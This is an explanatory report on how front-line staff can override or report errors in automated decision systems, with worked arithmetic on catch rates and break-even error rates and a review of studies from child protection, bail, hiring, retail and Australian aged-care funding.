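# Override Powers and Staff Reporting Channels in Automated Decision Systems

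## How front-line staff can catch an automated error

An automated decision system is software that uses fixed rules or a learned model to make a decision about a person or recommend one to staff. Public agencies use these systems to set benefits and hours of care, insurers use them to approve or refuse treatment, and police forces use them to set priorities. Front-line staff, such as caseworkers, assessors, nurses and claims handlers, usually enter the facts, see the result or deal with the person it affects. They are often the first to see that a result is wrong, and two safeguards depend on them. An override is when a staff member replaces the system's result in one case with a different one. A reporting channel lets staff tell the organisation that the system itself may be faulty.

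Staff do not always have the power to override an automated decision. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), assessors in Australia cannot change an algorithm's home-care result for an older person, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged the government to let them do so.

### One decision, from entry to appeal

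In an invented case, a woman of 79 applies to her local authority for help at home. An assessor visits and fills in a form on a tablet. One question asks whether the applicant can wash and dress alone. She has Parkinson's disease and cannot do so on about half her mornings, but she can on the morning of the visit, so the assessor ticks yes. The software turns the answers into points, adds them up and looks up the total in a table, which gives seven hours of help a week. The figure appears on the assessor's screen. The authority then posts a notice, and the applicant has some weeks to appeal.

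At the entry stage, both women know about the bad mornings, so either could see that the tick is misleading. Neither can see how much it will reduce the applicant's hours, because no result exists yet. The people who could spot a mistake inside the rule are the programmers and policy staff, who know the point values but have never met the applicant. Once the result appears, the assessor knows both the figure and the person she visited. She is also the last person to see the result before the decision takes effect. When the notice arrives, the applicant can compare seven hours with her own needs, but if it omits the points, she will not know which answer reduced her hours. A reviewer can look at everything, but only if the applicant appeals.

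Some systems have no human assessor. The public-policy lecturer Laura Davy points out in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, sent out debt notices without human involvement in individual cases. In such a system, the first person who can spot an error is the one who receives the notice.

Where there is an assessor, her chance of noticing an error depends a good deal on the information she is shown. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that draws on psychology, computer science and law, treats monitoring as a problem of detecting signals. The overseer needs cues that are available in time, and has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A screen that shows only "7 hours" gives the assessor no cue beyond her memory of the visit.

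*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) is a field study of call workers in child welfare, who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to pass on for investigation. A tool gave them a risk score for each call, but some scores were wrong because it miscalculated inputs about families' past contact with child welfare. The workers changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, but they followed it only in part, and their freedom to contradict it reduced the effect of the bad scores. A plausible reason for their success is that they could still see the correct history in the data system. They would have had little to check the score against if it had been their only information about the family.

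Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result without enough checking, makes staff less likely to catch errors. According to Davy, people defer to an algorithm's output because it looks neutral, and a professional who disagrees starts to look like the biased one. Working conditions add to the problem. Gaube and colleagues point to long stretches of passive monitoring, which people do badly, and to productivity targets that reward accepting the machine's output quickly.

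### Case errors and system faults

The seven hours are a case error, a wrong result in one case because the system lacked or misread a fact. If assessors often left the question about help at night blank when a visit ran short, and the code counted a blank as "needs no help", everyone with a blank in that field and a real need at night would get too few hours. That would be a system fault, a defect in the rules, data, code or legal basis that makes results wrong in many cases.

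Legal basis belongs in that definition because software can work as designed and still produce unlawful results. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic cancellations of income support made without considering the jobseeker's circumstances. The summary in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* attributes the problem to a system that was never updated after the law changed. A staff member who checks such a result against the rules on her screen will find no error.

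An override suits the case error, because the assessor changes seven hours to fourteen and the applicant gets her help this week. Overriding a result caused by the blank-field fault corrects that result but not the code, so the next applicant with a blank field depends on her own assessor also noticing the error. A conscientious office can even hide the fault by overriding every bad result, because its complaints stop while other offices go on issuing the wrong hours.

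A report, unlike an override, can lead the authority to correct the code for everybody who applies after the fix. But the authority must first confirm the fault, rewrite the rule and test it, which doesn't help the woman who is waiting for an answer now. The fix also doesn't help people whose cases closed last year. They need a look-back review, in which the authority searches past decisions for people the fault harmed so it can correct their cases.

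Gaube and colleagues make much the same distinction in different terms. Real-time oversight means halting, modifying or overriding single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system, often using data that has built up over days or weeks. They stress that these are roles and that one person can fill several. In their example, a radiologist overrides a diagnostic tool's reading for one patient and also reports the pattern to the people who can change the tool.

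An assessor who sees one implausible figure often cannot tell whether she mistyped something, the applicant is unusual, or a blank field is producing the same figure in every office in the country. She will rarely report a system fault if she must prove it first, and the applicant will have to wait if she cannot override until the cause is found. She therefore needs to be able to report and override on the evidence she has.

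A staff member's report follows the escalation path, the fixed sequence of people, deadlines and powers through which a disputed case or report passes until someone decides it. Someone on that path may hold stop authority, the power to suspend a system or one of its rules while the organisation examines a suspected fault. If no one has this power, a faulty system keeps issuing the same wrong results during the examination.

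### Forms of override power

An override restriction is any rule, software setting or penalty that prevents or discourages an override. The definition is wide because a staff member may have full permission on paper and still face a long justification form, or a manager who queries every change. The table applies the five main forms of formal override power to the applicant with seven hours.

| Form | What the assessor may do | Errors that remain |
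|---|---|---|
| None | Correct a wrong entry and run the software again | All those that survive accurate entries |
| Listed grounds only | Change the hours if the case fits a ground on the list, such as terminal illness | Those that the drafters of the list did not foresee |
| One-way | Raise the hours but never lower them, or the reverse | All those in the other direction |
| With approval | Propose fourteen hours for a supervisor to accept or refuse | Those that the supervisor wrongly refuses, or reaches too late |
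| Free | Enter fourteen hours and record a reason | Those that she misses or leaves alone |

The Australian home-care tool belongs in the second row. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include guidance that limits overrides to a few pathways, such as end-of-life care, and rules out changes to a person's ongoing level of home support. Organisations can also combine the forms, for example by letting staff raise a risk score freely but requiring a supervisor's approval to lower it.

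When staff correct an entry, the software still produces the result, so the correction is not an override. The distinction matters most where staff have no override, because they can then change only the entries. Our assessor could honestly revise the answer about washing and dressing, but not invent a need to reach fourteen hours. If she invented one, the authority's records would no longer show that the rule had failed.

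### The catch rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong results that staff correct before they take effect. For staff to correct an error they must notice it, have permission to change the result, and then go ahead and change it. That gives a product:

catch rate = chance of noticing × chance of having permission × chance of acting

Each factor after the first applies only to errors that met the earlier conditions. The chance of having permission is the share of noticed errors that staff are allowed to change, which can differ from the share of all errors they are allowed to change. The chance of acting is the share of errors that staff change out of those they notice and are allowed to change. With these definitions, the formula is exact even if the three factors are not independent.

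*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight, which give philosophical support for multiplying the terms in the equation. The overseer must know that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it (epistemic access), have such an action available (causal power), be able to carry it out (self-control) and want to do so (fitting intentions). Epistemic access corresponds roughly to noticing and causal power to permission, while self-control and fitting intentions both bear on acting. A person who fails any one condition will not reliably prevent the harm, however well she meets the others. Multiplying the terms reflects this because a single zero makes the product zero, which it would not do to an average.

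Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 400 of them are wrong (these numbers are invented). Staff notice 200 of the errors, but the rules let them change only 30% of those, or 60. They act on 70% of the 60 and so catch 42 errors, or 10.5% of the 400. If the rules let them change all 200 and they still acted on 70%, they would catch 140, or 35%. Of the 260 errors left, staff would have missed 200 and noticed but not changed 60.

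The same arithmetic shows which improvement would help most. Staff in this example catch 42 errors. They would catch 84 if they noticed every error, and 60 if they were always willing to act. Full permission to make changes would raise the total to 140, because permission is the smallest factor here, though it may not be elsewhere. If staff are just as willing to act but notice only 10% of the errors and may change 90% of what they notice, they catch about 25 of the 400, and removing the restriction adds about three.

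The assumption that behaviour stays the same is a large one, because the factors can affect one another. Staff who cannot act may stop looking. If the restriction has already reduced noticing from 50% to 30%, staff catch about 25 errors under it instead of 42. Lifting it then raises the catch to 84 if noticing stays at 30%, or 140 if it returns to 50%. With many more results open to change, staff who are short of time may also act on a smaller share of them. If that share falls from 70% to 40%, the unrestricted catch falls from 140 to 80.

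The evidence that staff stop looking for errors when they can't influence the system is indirect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and theories of work motivation, links the ability to influence a system with the overseer's sense that her contribution is meaningful. It also suggests that satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely. This is a reason to expect staff to pay less attention when doing so has no effect, but the paper doesn't estimate how much less or how quickly.

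False overrides and the override rate are easy to confuse with the catch rate. A false override replaces a correct result with a wrong one, which the catch rate doesn't count. The override rate is the share of all results that staff change, rightly or wrongly. In the example, an override rate of 3% could mean 140 catches and 160 false overrides, or 300 false overrides and no catches. The override rate is simple to count from the system's logs, but measuring the catch rate takes an audit to find out how many results were wrong.

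### Why appeals are a weak substitute

Appeals protect individuals who get a wrong result, and an organisation may cite them in defence of restricting overrides. But as a way of detecting errors they have several weaknesses. The most obvious is delay, because an appeal can begin only after a decision. American health insurers, for instance, often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before it goes ahead. In 2025, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private branch of the public programme for older Americans, had 14 calendar days to decide a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. A patient wrongly refused at the deadline has already waited that long before they can appeal.

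Most people never appeal a denial. The health-policy research organisation KFF, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, found that 11.5% of denials in Medicare Advantage that year were appealed, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. The figures include denials by both people and software, and an overturned denial may have been correct when the insurer made it, since a doctor may have sent new documents afterwards.

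The 80.7% success rate covers only the denials that people appealed, which are not a random sample, so it can't be used as an error rate for all denials. Take 1,000 denials at these proportions and count an overturned denial as wrong. There are 115 appeals, and about 93 succeed. If none of the other 885 denials was wrong, appeals caught every error. If those 885 were wrong just as often as the appealed ones, another 714 errors went uncorrected and appeals caught only 11.5% of the total. The appeal figures are compatible with both. Some people appeal because their case is strong, which would mean that unappealed denials are wrong less often. Others with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal, or have no doctor willing to write the letter. Success rates also differ between programmes. LeadingAge, an association of American providers of services for older people, reports from KFF's analysis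 of 2025 data that insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes.

An appeal does not always end in a ruling either. People who contest an Australian home-care result often do not know the reasoning behind their score, and the process can be cumbersome and stressful, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The department had closed 606 requests for review by early June 2026. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that 215 of them were withdrawn, nearly as many as the 224 in which the department affirmed the decision (92) or changed it or set it aside (132).

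Appeals also miss errors in the applicant's favour. The applicant with seven hours has a reason to complain, but a neighbour mistakenly given twenty by the same software does not, and an insurer will not hear from a patient whose treatment it approved in error. If a fault gives some people too much and others too little, the appeals office will therefore see only the cases of those who got too little. And if the reviewer has to apply the same faulty rule, even the people who do appeal will get the same wrong answer again.

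## Estimating whether overrides will remove more errors than they add

Overrides can catch errors that never reach an appeal, but they can also replace correct decisions with wrong ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 400 errors, if staff caught 140 errors but made 160 false overrides, 420 errors would remain, 20 more than without overrides. An organisation considering overrides needs to estimate both the errors staff would catch and the false overrides they would make.

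### The break-even condition

Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of wrong results that staff correct (the catch rate), and f the share of correct results that they spoil. Staff remove an error in e·h of all decisions and add one in (1 − e)·f of them, so per decision:

errors removed = e·h − (1 − e)·f

Suppose the software gets 5% of results wrong, and staff correct 40% of the wrong results and spoil 2% of the correct ones. In 1,000 decisions, staff fix 20 of the 50 errors and spoil 19 of the 950 correct results, so overrides remove a net one error. Now suppose the vendor reduces the software's error rate to 2%, and staff correct and spoil results at the same rates as before. They fix 8 of the 20 errors and spoil 19.6 of the 980 correct results, so overrides now add about 12 errors per 1,000 decisions, because staff have fewer errors to fix and more correct results to spoil.

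Setting the expression to zero gives the error rate at which overrides break even:

e = f / (f + h)

With h at 40% and f at 2%, the break-even error rate is 4.8%. Overrides remove more errors than they add only if the software is wrong more often than this. At a 5% error rate, 1,000 decisions would lead to 20 catches and 19 false overrides. At a 2% error rate, they would lead to 8 catches and about 20 false overrides.

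At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 correct results for every wrong one, so a change in f affects the number of errors 19 times as much as an equal change in h. Raising h by one percentage point removes half an error per 1,000 decisions, while raising f by one point adds 9.5. When an office is close to break-even, it is therefore hard to tell whether overrides remove more errors than they add. In the 5% example, the gain disappears once f reaches 2.1%, and estimating f to within a tenth of a point would require auditing about 75,000 correct results.

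The formula leaves out overrides that replace one wrong result with another, such as changing seven hours of care to twenty when the right answer is fourteen. It also compares staff using software with software alone, whereas many studies compare staff using a tool with staff working without it. A tool can help staff make fewer errors even if they would make fewer still by never overriding it.

### When the two errors do unequal harm

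The formula so far counts every error equally. Let a be the harm done by an error that staff remove and b the harm done by an error that they add. Then:

harm avoided = a·e·h − b·(1 − e)·f

If staff may override only refusals of care, the errors they remove are wrongful refusals and the errors they add are awards to people who don't qualify. The rate e is now the error rate among refusals. If e is 2%, overrides correct 8 wrongful refusals per 1,000 refusals and add 19.6 wrongful awards, a net increase of about 12 errors. But if the authority regards a wrongful refusal as three times as harmful as a wrongful award, the 8 corrections count for 24 against 19.6, so overrides reduce total harm even though they increase the number of errors. Overrides break even when a wrongful refusal is 2.45 times as harmful as a wrongful award.

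Weighting errors by harm can also turn a gain into a loss. At a 5% error rate, if a false override does twice the harm of the error it was meant to prevent, the gain of 1 per 1,000 becomes a loss of 18. The weights are a judgement about harm, so an audit cannot supply them. An authority should agree on them before it sees how they affect the result.

Rare but enormous errors should be considered separately, because catching one may outweigh many false overrides. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, give examples from automatic pricing, where unsupervised software priced a textbook at $23 million and offered thousands of other products for a penny each. The penny prices cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Almost anybody who looked at those prices would have rightly changed them.

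### Overrides in child protection

The best recent evidence in favour of staff comes from a trial at an American county's child-protection agency. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether teams could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. Teams of about five people looked up the family's history, discussed the report and chose about 30% of cases for investigation. They did not have to consult the score and could decide against it.

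Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as before, so they were choosing better on other grounds rather than following the score. According to the meeting notes, teams with the score mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often, which may explain their better choices. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and left the team more attention for the new allegation. The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

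So the tool helped the staff, but whether the staff also improved on the tool is harder to establish, because the law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by assuming that the algorithm would select for investigation the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores. They used the child's actual outcome where the algorithm and the staff agreed. They assumed that children whom only the staff had investigated would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have selected, they tried a range of values for the benefit of a visit.

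At realistic values, staff with the score did better than this generous version of the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that staff and algorithm together would outperform automation is stronger than this comparison supports. A real agency run by the algorithm would probably have done worse than the generous version, though nobody can say by how much.

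Another of their tests bears more directly on overrides. It looked at children who had the top score of 20 but whom the team decided not to investigate. When teams could not see the score, these children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control-group average. When teams could see it, the figure was only 0.1, though the difference is suggestive (p = 0.07). A rule forcing teams to investigate every top-scoring child would therefore have gained little.

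The older evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the tool studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* miscalculated scores. The study analysed 11,802 referrals from around the tool's launch in August 2016. A high enough score marked a family for mandatory investigation, which a worker could skip only with a supervisor's approval. Workers sent investigators to 66% of all marked families, and to 57% of those marked only because of a miscalculated score.

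The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported their choices, as more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

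The formula shows why these figures don't prove that overrides did more good than harm. Suppose a mandatory mark is wrong if a correct calculation would not have produced it. Workers overrode 43% of the wrong marks, which gives h, and a little under 34% of the correct ones, which gives f. At those rates, overrides would break even only if about 40% of all the marks were wrong. However, a family with a correctly calculated mark may not need a visit, for example because an investigator was there last month, so some of the overrides that this count treats as mistakes were probably good decisions. The study does show that workers could partly tell wrong scores from right ones, which is necessary for overrides to help at all.

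Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparity at the same agency and repeated the analysis after the county sent them corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the new results, which cover 35,697 children. If the tool had decided alone, the agency would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

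Part of that narrowing arises because the workers investigated fewer children than the tool-only rule would have required. That rule calls for investigating every child the tool labels high risk, or 58% of the children. Fewer investigations tend to mean a smaller gap in percentage points. But the ratio between the two rates also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16, so the smaller number of investigations can't account for all of the narrowing.

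In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also doubt this measure of accuracy, because an investigation can change what happens to the child and because the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool. Anyone estimating e for a predictive system will have both problems.

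### Overrides in bail, hiring and retail

Bail judges appear to do much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

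A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more of them reoffend or miss court, however well she chooses. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Judges had detained some of those people, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. They plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to a judge who releases everybody.

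By this measure, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. A court can't identify the better judges by counting overrides, because good and bad judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. It also can't rely on individual track records, because the estimates for single judges are mostly too imprecise.

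The law in that city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison unusually fair. A caseworker who has to balance safety, cost and a client's wishes could look unskilled if judged on only one of them, even if she is doing her job well.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. The firms adopted a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could override its ratings. The data for the period after adoption cover 445 managers and 91,000 hires. Introducing the test lengthened new workers' stays by about a quarter, but managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays.

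Managers in this study did not make exceptions at random, and the data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would therefore seem to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where such cases should be less common, and the result held. They also found that green applicants whom managers first passed over and later hired stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The data on output per hour, which only some firms recorded, showed no sign that the exceptions were better workers while they stayed.

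Kesavan and Kushwaha avoided these difficulties by randomising whether overrides took effect. They worked with an American car-parts retailer whose software flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves. Buyers rejected more than half of the flags, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in randomly selected others.

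*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants' overrides at a car parts company reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline. If the company had looked only at the average, it would have abolished all overrides, including those that increased its profits.

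### What makes staff override

The formula treats h and f as fixed, but both depend on how the organisation presents the software's results. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. She argues that a recommendation changes the consequences the judge faces for a decision. An office that replaces a bare score with an explicit recommendation should therefore expect h and f to change, even with the same staff and model.

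Staff may also accept advice more readily for some groups than for others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a paper by Albright on bail in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Calculating f separately for each group would reveal such a pattern, which an overall figure can hide.

Reducing the number of overrides does not necessarily remove the bad ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Defendant misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their previous behavior soon after the election.

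The formula leaves out one benefit of overrides, which is that they may make staff more willing to use the software. It assumes that the software's result stands if nobody changes it, but staff who distrust a tool may ignore it if they can. Experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites, found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily when they have some control over its output, and that they will knowingly give up some accuracy to get that control. Where use of the tool is voluntary, the right comparison may be between staff who adjust its results and staff who don't use it. This argument is much weaker for a benefits system that issues its result whether staff like it or not.

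### Why the findings differ

Overrides do better when staff have relevant information that the system lacks, and when the system is not working as designed. These two conditions explain much of the disagreement between these studies.

| Staff | What they knew that the system did not | System working as designed? | Effect of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call workers | The call itself and the correct family history | No | Fewer decisions followed wrong scores; net effect unclear |
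| Child-protection teams in the trial | The new allegation and recent changes in the family | Yes | Outcomes at least comparable to the algorithm alone |
| Car-parts buyers, new products | Suppliers' news of early demand | Yes, but without a sales history | Higher profit |
| Car-parts buyers, older products | Probably little of use | Yes | Lower profit |
| Bail judges | Details of the charge and the defendant's circumstances | Yes | More misconduct for about 90% of judges |
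| Hiring managers | Interviews and CVs | Yes | Shorter stays in the job |

The car-parts experiment gives the most persuasive evidence on the role of information, because the company, the buyers and the software were the same throughout. The software had no sales record to learn from when a part was new, but the buyers could ask their suppliers how it was selling. Dealerships handle most repairs during a car's warranty period, so the manufacturers that supply them see demand for a part before independent retailers do.

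But extra information isn't enough, as the last two rows of the table show. Hiring managers had met the applicants, and judges had details that the algorithm did not use, but the extra information made the less skilled judges' decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges and found that the less skilled ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

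Feedback may be part of the reason. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they recruited, so they had little chance to learn that the people they made exceptions for were leaving early. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers who work alongside their recruits may be better able to correct mistaken beliefs. Discussion may also help, since the child-protection teams decided together and a member with a weak reason for ignoring the score had to give it in front of colleagues. Grimon and Mills could not test this properly because they had no individual decision-makers to compare with the teams.

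By these standards, the home-care assessor in the earlier example has a strong case for an override. She knows about the bad mornings, the form has no place to record them, and they directly affect how much help the applicant needs. If she had raised the hours because the applicant reminded her of her own mother, she would be more like the judges who overreacted to a shocking case.

The other condition, whether the system is working, mainly affects e, and it can determine whether overrides help or harm. When the software has a 2% error rate, overrides add about 12 errors per 1,000 decisions. If the blank-field fault raises the error rate to 10% and staff behave as before, they fix 40 errors and spoil 18 correct results per 1,000 decisions, so overrides remove 22 errors overall.

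Over a long period, these overrides would remove as many errors as they add if the fault were present about 35% of the time. If faulty results are so odd that staff catch 70% of them, that figure falls to 18%. Either would be a terrible record for a benefits system, so the possibility of a fault doesn't justify unlimited overrides when errors do equal harm. That possibility is a better argument for them when the fault does severe harm, such as by cutting off people's care. Much also depends on whether staff have something to check the faulty output against, as the Allegheny workers did.

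### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, sees the evidence on overrides as a reason to distrust the laws that rely on them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. He argues that most research shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool on the grounds that a person will check its results, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

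A defender of overrides can reply that staff can be useful without being reliable. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, and staff correct 40% of its errors while wrongly changing only 1% of its correct results, they remove a net 10.5 errors per 1,000 decisions. That improvement is worthwhile, but the agency still issues about 40 wrong decisions per 1,000. If it tells the public that a trained person checks every case, people will probably expect far fewer. The reply therefore addresses Green's doubts about whether oversight works, but not his complaint about false assurance.

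Newer evidence also makes Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively look too strong. Green wrote before the child-protection trial, in which staff who were free to disregard the score did at least as well as a generous estimate of how the algorithm would have done alone. In the bail study, only a tenth of judges used overrides successfully, and Angelova and colleagues conclude from that group that one oversight policy may not suit every decision-maker. This is also a problem for Green's opponents, because a law requiring a human decision gives the best and worst judges the same power.

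Green does not want governments to hand decisions over to algorithms. He would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and its plan for human oversight, with evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. In the terms used here, the agency would have to show that it has estimated e, h and f.

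Those estimates are hard to get before launch. Laboratory tests with invented cases may mislead, because staff may behave differently when a real child is at risk. A field experiment like the car-parts retailer's would mean ignoring staff corrections for some claimants, which is much harder to defend when the corrections affect somebody's care than when they affect stocks of car parts. An easier approach is to run the software on live cases while staff continue to decide them as before. Staff would record which of the software's results they would have changed, and independent reviewers would then work out the right answer for a sample of cases. The resulting values of h and f would be rough, because people may override more freely when their overrides have no effect, but they would still show whether the agency was near 4.8%.

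## Choosing which results staff may change

An agency whose estimates come out near break-even can allow some kinds of override and not others. The car-parts retailer would have earned more by letting its buyers overrule the software on new products only. A benefits agency can similarly restrict overrides by type of case, by the direction of the change, or by who has to agree to it. Any such restriction will block some good overrides along with the false ones, so the agency needs to be clear about what it protects and which facts it keeps out of decisions.

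### The case for binding staff to the result

Fairness between applicants is the main argument for a strict rule. Support at Home, the Australian government's home-care programme, has eight ongoing funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A mistake of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. If assessors could move people between levels freely, two neighbours with the same needs might get funding that differed by A$10,000 because one had a softer assessor, or a daughter who knew what to ask for. The Australian health department has software set the level because it wants people with similar characteristics and needs to get the same funding.

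A strict rule also controls spending. The assessor meets the applicant but not the people further down the queue, so she will tend to raise results rather than lower them. Suppose assessors complete 100,000 assessments a year and raise one result in ten by a level worth A$10,000 (these numbers are invented). That adds A$100 million a year, and if the budget is fixed, other people wait longer. In Australia, more than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Money was not the immediate constraint, though, since an MP told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The minister blamed a shortage of provider capacity.

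Assessors also gain some protection if they cannot change the result. A family can put pressure on an assessor who has discretion, and she may find it hard to refuse them in their own home. Without that discretion, the family has less reason to press her, and she has less opportunity to favour a friend.

These arguments for banning overrides are good, but software only guarantees the same result for the same answers. Two assessors can still give different answers about the same woman because one sees her on a good morning and the other on a bad one, and a ban doesn't change that. An agency could measure how much a ban improves consistency by sending two assessors separately to a few hundred applicants and comparing how often their final results agree, with and without overrides. If most of the disagreement comes from the assessors' answers, a ban will improve consistency very little.

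### A complete ban in Arkansas

Until 2016, the nurses who assessed elderly and disabled people for Arkansas's Medicaid home-care programme used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours of care. The state then had an algorithm set the hours from the assessment answers, arguing that this was more objective than relying on individual nurses. Many people lost hours although their condition had not improved. The nurses could see this but could no longer change the hours.

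Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost care. The lawsuit revealed that the software handled some conditions wrongly, including cerebral palsy, so some people had received too few hours even by the state's own rules. A nurse with discretion could have restored those hours without understanding the code. In 2018 a state judge barred the use of the algorithm because the state had not given proper public notice of the change. The ruling did not establish that nurses must have discretion, and nobody had shown that their earlier allocations were accurate. The case better supports letting nurses correct system faults, because once they had lost their discretion, patients had to wait for lawyers to find an error that was visible at the bedside.

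A complete ban on changing results makes more sense when staff know nothing relevant beyond the data entered in the system. If a pension depends only on age and years of contributions, an official who thinks the amount is wrong must think that a date or the calculation is wrong. She can correct a wrong date herself and report an error in the calculation.

### Listed grounds in Australia

Australian assessors visit the applicant and complete the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital form with 11 standard clinical instruments that they use as needed. An algorithm then sets the funding level in three layers. It classifies the applicant's functional abilities, accounts for how far existing help meets her needs, and adjusts for compounding factors that make her situation more complex than that of people with similar abilities. A separate algorithm sets her priority in the queue. A second official,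 the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision.

People had a larger role when the tool began. Assessors tried an early version on 22,002 people in a three-month trial from April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed the trial data, mainly for a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments without determining the funding. It did not examine whether the software could adequately replace a human decision-maker, and it listed the possibility that a person would still make the decision as a limitation on its opinion. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding.

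Early guidance led assessors to expect that they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, according to HelloCare (2026). However, The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision to remove overrides dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If both accounts are right, the government had decided to remove overrides about a year and a half before the programme started, while assessors still believed they could use their judgement.

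The new limits took effect with the programme on 1 November 2025, in version 8.1 of the assessment manual. Assessors could override a result to recommend a short-term pathway, such as restorative care or end-of-life care. They could also recommend residential care, but not together with ongoing home support. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4, or give ongoing support to a person the software had found ineligible. Officials planned to call the assessment organisations about the change the day before the launch.

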